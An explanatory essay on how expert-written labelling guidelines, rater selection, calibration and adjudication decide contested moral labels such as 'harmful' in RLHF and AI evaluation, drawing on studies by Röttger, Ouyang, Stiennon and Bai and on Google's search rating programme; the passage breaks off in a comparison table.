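# Expert-written guidelines applied by trained raters: how the design works and where the moral judgment is made

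## Who writes the guideline, who rates and who settles disputes

Data annotation, or labelling, means attaching human judgments to data so that a computer system can learn from them or its makers can test it. Some labels record facts, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, while others record moral judgments. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to avoid harmful answers needs a large set of answers that people have marked "harmful" or "not harmful", and someone has to decide what counts as harmful.

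Many companies divide the labelling work among different people. Specialists write a guideline, the written instructions for labelling an item. The company then trains raters to apply it, and either the company or its contractor pays them. These are often lay raters, who have no specialist standing in the subject. When raters disagree, an expert or a senior rater decides the case.

Critics argue that training turns lay raters into proxies for whoever wrote the guideline, so that a few people's values look like the judgment of many. They also argue that the finished labels don't show who made the moral judgment. Both criticisms matter most for contested labels such as "harmful", "offensive" and "hateful", where informed people disagree because their values differ rather than because someone is mistaken.

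In an invented example, a company's guideline tells raters to mark an answer as harmful if it "mocks a protected group for a religious practice". A user asks a chatbot for something funny about a head covering worn by members of a certain religion, and the chatbot jokes about how long they take to leave the house in the morning. One person hears the kind of teasing that goes on in families, while another hears a majority laughing at a minority's faith. They could agree on every fact about the joke, including who finds it funny, and still disagree about whether to mark it as harmful.

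### From the guideline to the finished label

Policy staff, lawyers or researchers who study hate speech might write the guideline. Besides defining hate speech, they have to decide which groups are protected, whether mocking a custom amounts to mocking the people who keep it, and how to treat a joke that a believer might tell. They usually add worked examples because a rule alone leaves a lot open to interpretation. If they break the guideline into separate criteria with scores or levels, the result is a rubric.

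The firm then recruits raters and tests them on gold labels, which are answers that the designers or their experts fixed in advance. If the experts marked the head-covering joke "harmful", a candidate who marks it "not harmful" loses the point, however good her reasons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists other recruitment choices, including how many raters to hire, whether they should represent the wider population, and whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. Coyne finds that designers make these choices in very different ways and often explain them only partly or not at all.

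The raters then calibrate in practice rounds. They label the same items, see where they differ from the gold labels or from one another, and get corrections. A rater who let the joke pass because it was "only about clothes" learns that the authors meant "religious practice" to include dress.

Raters then label items for which nobody has fixed an answer. (The firm can mix in a few gold items to catch raters who have drifted.) Several raters may label the same item and disagree. The firm can take the majority's label, record the split as a percentage, or ask the raters to exchange reasons and reconsider, which is called deliberation. It can also use adjudication, in which a senior rater or expert replaces the conflicting labels with a single ruling. If three raters call the joke harmful, two don't, and the expert sides with the two, the joke goes into the dataset as "not harmful".

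### How labels change a chatbot

Engineers use the finished labels to test or train a model. To test a chatbot, they run it on a set of prompts and count how often raters mark its answers as harmful.

The best-known way of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Coyne describes it, raters rank several possible answers to one prompt, such as the joke and a polite refusal. If several raters have ranked the same answers, engineers combine their rankings. They use the results to build a reward model, a second program that scores any answer on how well it meets the raters' criteria. Finally, they fine-tune the chatbot, adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

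Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, fill in some of the machinery. Before any of this, engineers fine-tune the model on a curated set of prompts and good responses. In the last stage they add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to that earlier version, so that it can't wander off in pursuit of a high score. The link between rankings and scores is usually a formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the refusal scores r₁ and the joke scores r₂, then

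probability that a rater prefers the refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for the refusal gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

Once trained, the reward model scores answers that no rater has seen. A ruling on a single joke about a head covering may therefore, together with similar rulings, change how the chatbot handles religious humour in general. Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much on the raters' judgments.

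### Why firms divide the work

Expert time is expensive. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to train AI systems, offers dermatologists up to $250 an hour. A Guardian investigation, reproduced in Casilli's (2025) *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reports that generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the output of Google's AI products, start at $16 an hour and "super raters" at $21. At these rates, an hour of a dermatologist's time costs more than fifteen hours of a generalist's, though this compares the top rate for one kind of work with the bottom rate for another.

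Experts also have limited time, however much they are paid. Coyne describes one role that raters can play as "extension", in which they apply the designers' judgments to new cases that the designers lack the time or resources to decide. On this view, a good rater answers as the designers would have, and the designers may overrule her when she gets a case wrong.

The other attraction is consistency. Without a shared rule, the label on the joke would depend on which rater happened to draw it, and two nearly identical jokes could go into the training data with opposite labels. Engineers who want the chatbot to follow a single policy have reason to treat that as noise. (Whether it *is* noise, when the label is a contested one, is a large part of the dispute.)

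### The search-rating case

Google's rating of search results is an unusually well-documented case that long predates the current chatbots. The company published its rating guidelines in 2013. In *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015), it openly acknowledged that they reflect "what Google thinks search users want".

According to Google's overview, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), the programme had about 16,000 raters by late 2023. About 7,000 were in North America, and together the raters spoke more than 80 languages. Outside vendors employ the raters, who must pass a test on the guideline. In a typical task, Google samples perhaps a few hundred searches and shows raters two sets of results for each, one with a proposed change to the search engine and one without. Raters say which they prefer and why. They also score, on separate scales, how well each page achieves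 its purpose (from Lowest to Highest) and how well the result meets the searcher's need. Data scientists, product managers and engineers weigh these scores with other evidence, such as live experiments on a small share of users, and decide whether to launch the change. Google made more than 4,725 improvements to search in 2022.

Google says that no single rating moves a page up or down in the results, and that people could never rate all of the trillions of pages, which keep changing. It uses the ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. According to the same overview, ratings also improve those systems by supplying positive and negative examples. Google also says on a help page that raters categorise information for it, for instance by noting a page's language. The ratings therefore have an indirect effect on individual pages.

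Google's *General Guidelines* (September 2025) is 182 pages long. Google tells raters to leave out their personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs and political views, and to use their best judgment in representing the cultural standards of the place they rate for. The section on hatred is a real counterpart to the clause about the joke. Raters must give the Lowest rating to a page that promotes, condones or incites hatred against a "Specified Group", which can be defined by religion, caste, nationality, veteran status or other listed characteristics. Comedy about a group is not considered harmful unless it is clearly mean-spirited or has some other clear harmful impact. Google's examples of acceptable content include a stand-up routine that plays on stereotypes without being mean-spirited. Criticism of a religious doctrine does not count as an attack on the people who follow it.

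Suppose the head-covering joke appeared on a web page. Under Google's rules it would probably escape the Lowest rating, because teasing people about a slow morning is hard to call clearly mean-spirited. Under the invented clause a rater would probably have to mark it harmful, since the clause has no exception for good-natured comedy. A conscientious rater who worked for both firms could give the joke opposite verdicts without changing her mind, because each verdict depends on the rule that firm wrote.

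### Who does what for the AI laboratories

Search rating has since spread to AI output. The September 2025 edition added examples for judging AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows with search results, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) records. (YMYL is Google's shorthand for "Your Money or Your Life", topics such as health and finance where bad information can hurt people.)

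The Guardian spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies people to rate and moderate Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, one worker complains that raters got as little information as possible, or that their guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently. If that is typical, it undercuts one of the main reasons for having a guideline.

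The line between expert and lay work can also shift. Gemini's contract raters could once skip prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that Google withdrew that option and told raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was not their own. One contractor objected that this would reduce accuracy, since the prompt would no longer pass to someone who knew more. Google answered that contractors' ratings have no direct impact, much as it has long said of its search ratings.

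In the better-paid part of the industry, outside professionals now write many of the standards. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which supply lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists to write prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its output. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, Mint reports, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

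*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a long feature in Chinese by 科技迷M (2026), follows one such contractor, a former journalist and marketing writer who goes by Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might put to a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria that an ideal answer has to meet. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Mercor cancelled the project within days, and Katya's next job was to rate conversations between a chatbot and real users on criteria that included whether the chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone. The onboarding call for that job began 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

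So the same person wrote standards on one project and rated conversations against set criteria on the next. "Expert" and "rater" are project roles here, and a person's credentials don't determine which one she gets.

The feature also explains why AI companies pay professionals to spell out what good work looks like. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn programming by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. The companies have therefore spent billions of dollars in total on such guidance.

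These accounts come mostly from individual workers, several of them using false names, so they are better evidence that an arrangement exists than of how common it is. Katya and her colleagues were also largely putting the skills of a trade into words. A marketing writer has some claim to know what good copy is, but deciding whether a joke about a head covering is harmful requires a different kind of standing, and it is less obvious who has it.

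### What agreement measures

A firm that hires thousands of raters needs some check that they apply the guideline in the same way. Inter-rater agreement, how often raters give the same label, is the obvious one, but the raw percentage can flatter. If nearly all items are harmless, two raters who scarcely read them will agree most of the time. The statistic kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

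A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

In an invented example, two raters label 100 chatbot answers. Both say "harmful" on 5 and both say "not harmful" on 85. They split on the other 10, with each rater alone in saying "harmful" on five of them. Observed agreement is 90%, but most of that could be expected by chance. Each rater said "harmful" 10 times and "not harmful" 90 times. Two people labelling at random at those rates would both say "harmful" on 1% of items (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "not harmful" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. That gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The raw counts also show the weakness, since the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

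The same 90% agreement can give a much higher κ. If the raters had agreed on "harmful" for 45 items and "not harmful" for 45, and had disagreed on the remaining 10, with each rater saying "harmful" on five of them, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.8.

Raters can have a high κ and still be wrong, because κ measures only how consistently they agree with one another. Two raters who have learned the clause about religious practices may both consistently mark the joke "harmful". If the same two were trained on a clause that exempts affectionate humour, they may agree just as reliably on "not harmful". κ would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to judge which clause is better. Checking raters against gold labels doesn't solve this problem when a label is contested, because the gold labels are the designers' answers, which are what is in dispute.

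Raters can also share an error that nobody wrote into the guideline. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other strain at work, might push many raters' preferences in the same direction. Collecting more labels would not remove this shift, and checks on agreement would miss it because the raters would still agree. Their paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and does not show that it happens.

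## Guidelines that tell raters which belief to apply

A rater who marks the head-covering joke "harmful" may be giving her own opinion or reporting what the guideline implies, and the label looks the same either way. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset designers should choose between these in advance and tell the raters which one they want. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

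In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one belief set out in the guideline, even if they disagree with it. In own-view annotation, which Röttger and colleagues call "descriptive", raters report their own judgments so that the designers can learn how those judgments vary.

For the joke, the own-view question would be "Do you personally feel this is harmful?" A rater who grew up with that kind of teasing can truthfully answer no. The prescriptive question would be "Does this meet the criteria for 'harmful'?", with the clause about mocking a protected group for a religious practice attached. The same rater should answer yes to this question if she thinks the joke mocks believers for covering their heads, even if it made her laugh. Her two answers are consistent because the questions are different.

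Röttger and colleagues don't think either method is better in general. A researcher studying how people differ over religious humour needs raters' own views, while an engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs labels that follow the policy. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that do neither. They reviewed 11 datasets on hate speech and other abuse, and could not clearly place two of them under either method. The criteria for one of these two included whether a tweet "uses a *problematic* hashtag", which leaves the moral judgment to the rater.

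The choice also changes what disagreement means. Under a prescriptive guideline, a split vote indicates that either a rater misapplied the text or the text was inadequate. When raters give their own views, a split may be what the researcher wanted to find, or it may be a mistake, and there is no gold label to tell the two apart. Reducing the votes to a single label therefore makes sense for prescriptive data but defeats the purpose of collecting raters' own views, as *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, points out. Forty-eight of the datasets in that survey used a simple majority vote.

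Google's instructions to its search raters are hard to classify under either heading. They ban personal views, which sounds prescriptive, but nobody has written down in full the local cultural standards that raters must represent, so the rater has to supply them.

### The experiment with 60 raters

To compare the methods, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

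The posts came from an older dataset in which most posts had votes from three raters. The team used only posts on which the vote had split two to one, and picked 100 that the majority had called hateful and 100 that it had not.

The own-view group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The detailed-guideline group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. It was told to disregard personal feelings and had a link to the full criteria. The short-definition group answered the same question about criteria but had only a brief definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted either a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

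| Group | Text the raters received | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | No criteria | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | Full criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The raw percentages make the own-view group look more united than it was. Solving the formula for κ gives a chance agreement of about 67%, so these raters' agreement was only six or seven points above chance. The detailed-guideline group's agreement was about 22 points above chance, out of a possible 28 or 29.

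The short-definition group is the most informative of the three. Its raters answered a question about criteria and had a definition to apply, yet they agreed no more than people giving their personal opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided their raters. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views. The higher agreement in the group with detailed guidelines therefore appears to come from the detail in those guidelines.

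The short-definition group's prompt, as printed in the paper, lacks the request to disregard personal feelings. The gap between 72.5% and 93.7% therefore reflects two differences, the longer text and that request. A single sentence seems unlikely to account for most of the 21 points, but a fourth group, given the request and only the short definition, could have ruled that out.

The result shows that a detailed guideline can change the labels people give to the same posts. It doesn't show that the guideline was right, since one with different rulings might have produced the same κ. *CoPE* (2025) uses this possibility to train a small language model to label content. It trains the model on policies that contradict one another, each refined until inter-rater agreement reaches at least 0.9. The same post can then receive opposite labels under two policies, so the model can get both right only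 by reading the policy.

### Whether the raters changed their minds

Nobody asked the raters in the detailed-guideline group for their own views, so the experiment can't show whether reading the criteria changed those views. A rater who privately thought half her labels were wrong would have produced the same data as a rater persuaded by the guideline.

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing this. In the study, 56 people judged 20 German tweets about the European refugee crisis. Twenty-five of the people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Both groups said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

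Raters who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for raters who didn't. Those who saw it gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these raters partly aligned their own opinion with the definition.

That may be so, but people rated the tweets about equally offensive with the rule (3.49) and without it (3.42). The definition was also Twitter's own statement of what it forbids, so a reader could reasonably infer that Twitter ought to remove a tweet that matched it. On that reading, people had learned a rule but felt much the same about the tweets. A study of 56 people is too small to show which explanation is right.

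Ross and colleagues had also found a result similar to that of the short-definition group. Agreement was very low with or without the rule. Krippendorff's α, another measure that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Ross and colleagues concluded that raters needed more detailed instructions.

### Drafting and piloting the text

An appendix to *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a current method of writing such instructions to get consistent labels from professional experts. The paper is about a language model that Thomson Reuters trained mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. The method wasn't designed for moral labels, but its checklist is useful for them too.

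The checklist comes from an earlier analysis by Ruan and colleagues, who found that 77% of the evaluation guidelines they examined had at least one of eight kinds of flaw. The eight categories are ethical oversights, unconscious bias, ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, unaddressed edge cases, unwarranted assumptions about what raters already know, inflexible instructions, and "other".

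A language model first drafts the guidelines from the task definition, the possible labels and the known edge cases. A person then revises the draft against the checklist, because Chen and colleagues don't trust a model alone to catch ethical oversights or unconscious bias. Finally, a model searches the revised draft for remaining flaws.

The raters then do a calibration round. They label a shared batch independently and discuss their differences as a group, and the project's leaders update the guideline. The batch should be varied and include many edge cases, because an easy batch would not reveal the disagreements that matter. The leaders appoint a neutral expert beforehand to decide when two raters cannot agree. After the full round of labelling, only disputed items go back for discussion. Chen and colleagues recommend this workflow based on their own experience with it.

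The invented clause about religious practice would do badly on this checklist. It is unclear whether "mocks" requires contempt. The clause doesn't address jokes that believers tell about themselves, and it relies on raters knowing which head coverings are religious. The checklist is useful for finding these problems, but it doesn't show how to resolve them.

### How a revision settles a moral question

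Suppose five raters pilot the clause and split three to two on the joke. They discuss it and find that they all think it pokes fun at believers, and disagree only over whether affectionate teasing counts as mockery. The guideline's authors could add "Good-natured teasing does not count" or "Mockery counts whatever its tone". Either sentence would probably bring the raters into agreement the next time, but by adding it the authors would take a side in the moral dispute between the person who heard family teasing and the person who heard a majority laughing at a minority's faith.

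Some revisions only clarify what the guidelines mean. If raters split because they couldn't tell whether "practice" included clothing, the guideline writers need only explain what they meant. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) separates vague boundaries, which tighter guidance can often fix, from categories that overlap so much that the designers need to redraw them. The raters who split over affectionate teasing understood the clause well enough but disagreed about what it ought to cover, even though their split looks like a vague boundary and tighter guidance would remove it.

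In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) give a real example from Cisco, where they work on detecting harmful content. Cisco had defined harassment in three places: a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt for an automated classifier. The definitions contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance was harassment. The team debated the contradictions and wrote its decisions into a single document of more than 300 lines, which it calls a constitution.

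Later revisions work similarly. Several language models from different companies label the same conversations, and the team treats their disagreements as signs of a gap in the text. A person may also spot a bad label and give a direction such as "this should not be flagged, it is professional criticism". A model then drafts new wording, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. According to the paper, each round "converts an implicit ruling into an explicit one".

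Commercial pressure also affects these rulings. Berlin and Swanda note that customers switch off a moderation system that blocks too many legitimate conversations, so what counts as "harmful" has to be workable in deployment. A company can sensibly care about this, but it is a separate question from whether the person under attack has been wronged.

Revision usually stops when raters agree enough. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a κ of at least 0.8 and says two rounds are usually sufficient. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, calls for repeated calibration until disagreement falls within an "acceptable range".

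Disagreement that remains after a guideline is revised is hard to interpret. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which is the paper's evidence that the remaining disputes reflect real differences rather than an unclear guideline. This evidence is weak because five people choosing at random from the five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time, so a total split would be rare even under a bad guideline.

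### Later tests of how instructions move labels

In the most direct recent test of definitions, longer text did not always bring more agreement. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four kinds of bias. Each person rated six articles using one randomly assigned definition per kind of bias. The definitions for each kind covered three rival concepts, each in a short and a long version.

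The choice of concept shifted ratings for all four kinds of bias, most of all for linguistic bias. On a scale from 1 to 6, people whose definition concerned biased word choice rated articles 3.77 on average, while those whose definition concerned demeaning labels rated them 2.97. Length had a detectable effect only for linguistic bias, and that effect was smaller. For linguistic, gender and political bias, the choice of concept shifted ratings more for articles with middling scores than for clear-cut ones.

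Even so, people using the same definition didn't agree much. Overall α was 0.39, and it was only slightly higher with long definitions (0.40) than with short ones (0.35). This doesn't necessarily contradict the 93.7% agreement that Röttger and colleagues obtained with a detailed guideline, because Wessel and colleagues deliberately kept edge cases and counterexamples out of their long definitions, which only explained the same concept at greater length. They also had people respond to a statement beginning "In my opinion", which invites them to give their own view. Together, the studies suggest that extra explanation improves agreement little and that rulings on hard cases improve it a lot, though neither study varied the rulings alone.

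Worked examples can also lead workers to copy their wording. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which paid workers had written test questions for language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions followed the same few word patterns, and those patterns appeared in about 61% of the collected data. For one dataset, about 36% of the examples began "What is the name", as did about 59% of the questions that workers wrote. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the dominant patterns became much rarer.

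Those workers were writing questions, not making moral judgments, so the finding applies to moral judgments only by analogy. Still, if every example of mockery in a guideline concerned the same religion, raters might learn to look for that religion.

Features of the task that have nothing to do with the definition can also affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested five versions of the same labelling task and found that the version affected both the share of tweets that raters marked as hate speech or offensive and the performance of models trained on the labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) accordingly treats the design of a task as part of the measuring instrument. Even a guideline with a ruling for every case would therefore not determine the labels by itself.

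A guideline can also grow too detailed for people to use. Berlin and Swanda argue that raters can't keep hundreds of lines in mind, so they rely on intuition instead. They compared three people with three language models on 392 conversations, all working from the full constitutions. When judging whether a user intended harm, the people disagreed with one another on 301 per 1,000 conversations for nonviolent crime, while the models disagreed on about 84. The rates were closer for harassment (about 43 for people and 38 for models) and hate speech (23 and 14).

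The large gap is in a category that ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, while the gap is small for the two categories closest to contested moral labels. The rates are also not corrected for chance agreement. Because the test set has no hate speech category of its own, much of the agreement on hate speech may have been agreement that it was absent.

Some raters flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, or political criticism of public figures, without working through the written test. Berlin and Swanda count these as failures to apply the guideline, which they are in prescriptive annotation. They may also be cases in which the rater's own sense of harassment differed from Cisco's.

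### Gaps, persistent opinions and the choice of belief

Röttger and colleagues concede that no guideline can clearly settle every possible item. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and raters have to use their own judgment on items the guideline leaves unclear.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes one such gap. The researchers inferred the rules each rater seemed to follow when judging whether a chatbot's answers were safe, then compared them with rules inferred from the gold labels. Some raters treated it as unsafe for a chatbot to deflect a problematic remark without challenging it. The gold labels marked deflections as safe, but the written policy didn't say whether deflecting was enough, and the researchers accept that the raters had a point.

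They also concede that personal opinion still influences raters where the guideline gives an answer. They cite work by Sap and colleagues on racial bias in hate speech labelling, in which targeted prompts reduced the bias but did not remove it. They therefore recommend a varied group of raters even for prescriptive work, where in theory it shouldn't matter who applies the guideline. The guideline itself can also affect how much groups of raters differ. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites research on labelling arguments in which differences between social groups varied widely with the guideline they followed.

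Raters' experience on a project may affect how they apply its guideline. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), the researchers revised their guideline after several rounds of discussion and adjudication. A rater who was new to the project then marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two returning raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have had a lower threshold, or the returning raters may have been applying understandings from those discussions that weren't written into the guideline. One newcomer isn't enough to tell, but the second explanation would mean that new raters couldn't learn the full standard from the guideline alone.

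The last limit Röttger and colleagues describe is that someone has to choose which belief to encode. They see an advantage in a written guideline because others can inspect and challenge the chosen belief, but they warn that the choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in making it. For the clause about religious practice, the people writing it would need to hear from those who wear the head covering before the guideline is final. Some may enjoy the joke, and others may have heard it too often from strangers. A believer who joins later as a rater may know more about such jokes than anyone who wrote the clause, but she is instructed to leave her own opinion out.

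## How selection and training bring lay raters to agree with experts

The firm may test the believer in the last example before hiring her, using jokes much like the one about the head covering. If she passes, it may correct her practice labels, answer her questions, mix gold items into her work and dismiss her if she disagrees with the designers too often. These steps let the designers shape her labels by means other than the guideline's wording.

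The best-documented case, OpenAI's selection of raters for its InstructGPT model, is several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build values into language models, describes that selection but found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or later work.

### Hiring people who already agree

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, an earlier model, on answers that raters had written and on their rankings of the model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. The researchers wanted people who would notice sensitive content and handle it well, so they scored candidates in four ways.

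The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers themselves, flagging anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate flagged the same items. They also compared each candidate's rankings of model answers with their own. Candidates then wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Lastly, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. (OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to get a team with broad coverage.)

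The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

Selection of this kind can raise agreement without changing anybody's mind. Suppose a firm tests candidates on 20 jokes, ten of them clear cases and ten as contested as the one about the head covering. Every candidate agrees with the designers on the clear cases. On the contested ones, half the candidates give the designers' label for seven of the ten jokes, and the other half for three. The first group scores 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the second scores 13, or 65%. If the firm hires only candidates who score at least 75%, it keeps the first group and rejects the second. Agreement with the designers on contested jokes is then 70% among those hired, compared with 50% among all candidates. The rejected candidates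 may have understood every joke and simply judged the contested ones differently.

The effect of OpenAI's screening is less clear. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. Screening may still have increased the team's agreement with the researchers, which these figures don't measure. The figures are also weak evidence about contested labels, since only 6.9% of prompts in the reward model's training data were flagged for sensitive content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment.

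The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened team did. The researchers also divided their screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices the models had trained on, so the models had evidently learned preferences that carry over from one rater to another. But everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening and worked with the same researchers, so the test doesn't measure how well the preferences carry over to people who failed the screening.

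Some projects select raters again after work has begun. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers may assess raters' performance and appoint the best, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters".

### Correcting raters as they work

OpenAI had learned from an earlier project that instructions and examples might not be enough to bring raters to agree with researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), the researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. Scale mixed gold items into the real work and estimated how far to trust each rater. Even so, when asked to pick the best of four outputs, raters and researchers made the same choice less than half the time on two tasks, where guessing would have given 25%. The raters thought the trained models' summaries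 were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close this gap. They wanted to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Coyne calls this role extension.

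The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves and hiring a few raters to do the same. They discussed the disagreements, then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters did paid practice on a shared set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters stayed on if they met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

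The corrections continued during the main work. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the team could find disagreements and show them to the raters. The researchers occasionally did the task again to measure how well each rater matched them. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. The team fired the lowest performers.

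On the summaries that the researchers had labelled most often, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). The raters had therefore come about as close to the researchers' judgments as anyone could expect. Because the margins overlap, the figures don't show that raters agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with one another.

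Some rough arithmetic shows why 100% was never the right target. Suppose that each comparison has an answer that the researchers tend to favour, and that each researcher independently gives it with probability p. Two researchers then agree if both give the favoured answer or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 73%, p is about 0.84, so a rater who always gave the favoured answer would match any one researcher only about 84% of the time. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the real comparisons varied in difficulty, but 77% is not far below it.

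The study doesn't separate the effects of practice, feedback and dismissal. Dismissing raters may have helped less than one might expect, since leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate. Taking the most common label from three raters helped more. It raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so at least part of the remaining disagreement came from individual inconsistency rather than a taste that all the raters shared.

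Later OpenAI teams kept up this close contact. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) often had a second rater comment in detail on a finished task, and the first rater could reply. For InstructGPT, the researchers trained new raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to make this possible.

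Researchers could quickly change what raters rewarded. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, then had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on questions with fairly clear answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

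Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to their raters' preferences and also to their own, because they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions. They don't claim that they, their raters or OpenAI's customers are the right people to supply those preferences. They also note that most comparisons went to only one rater, to save money. When that rater had absorbed the researchers' view of an edge case, there was usually no second rater who might have judged it differently.

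### Leaving "helpful" and "harmless" to the raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a looser approach, in which Anthropic largely let raters of an early assistant use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

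The team selected these raters by spot-checking their writing, not for agreement. It guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor by the standards of OpenAI's work.

| Project | How the team chose raters | What guided the raters | Agreement with researchers |
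|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Speed and agreement in paid practice | Detailed instructions and regular corrections | 77% on one subset |
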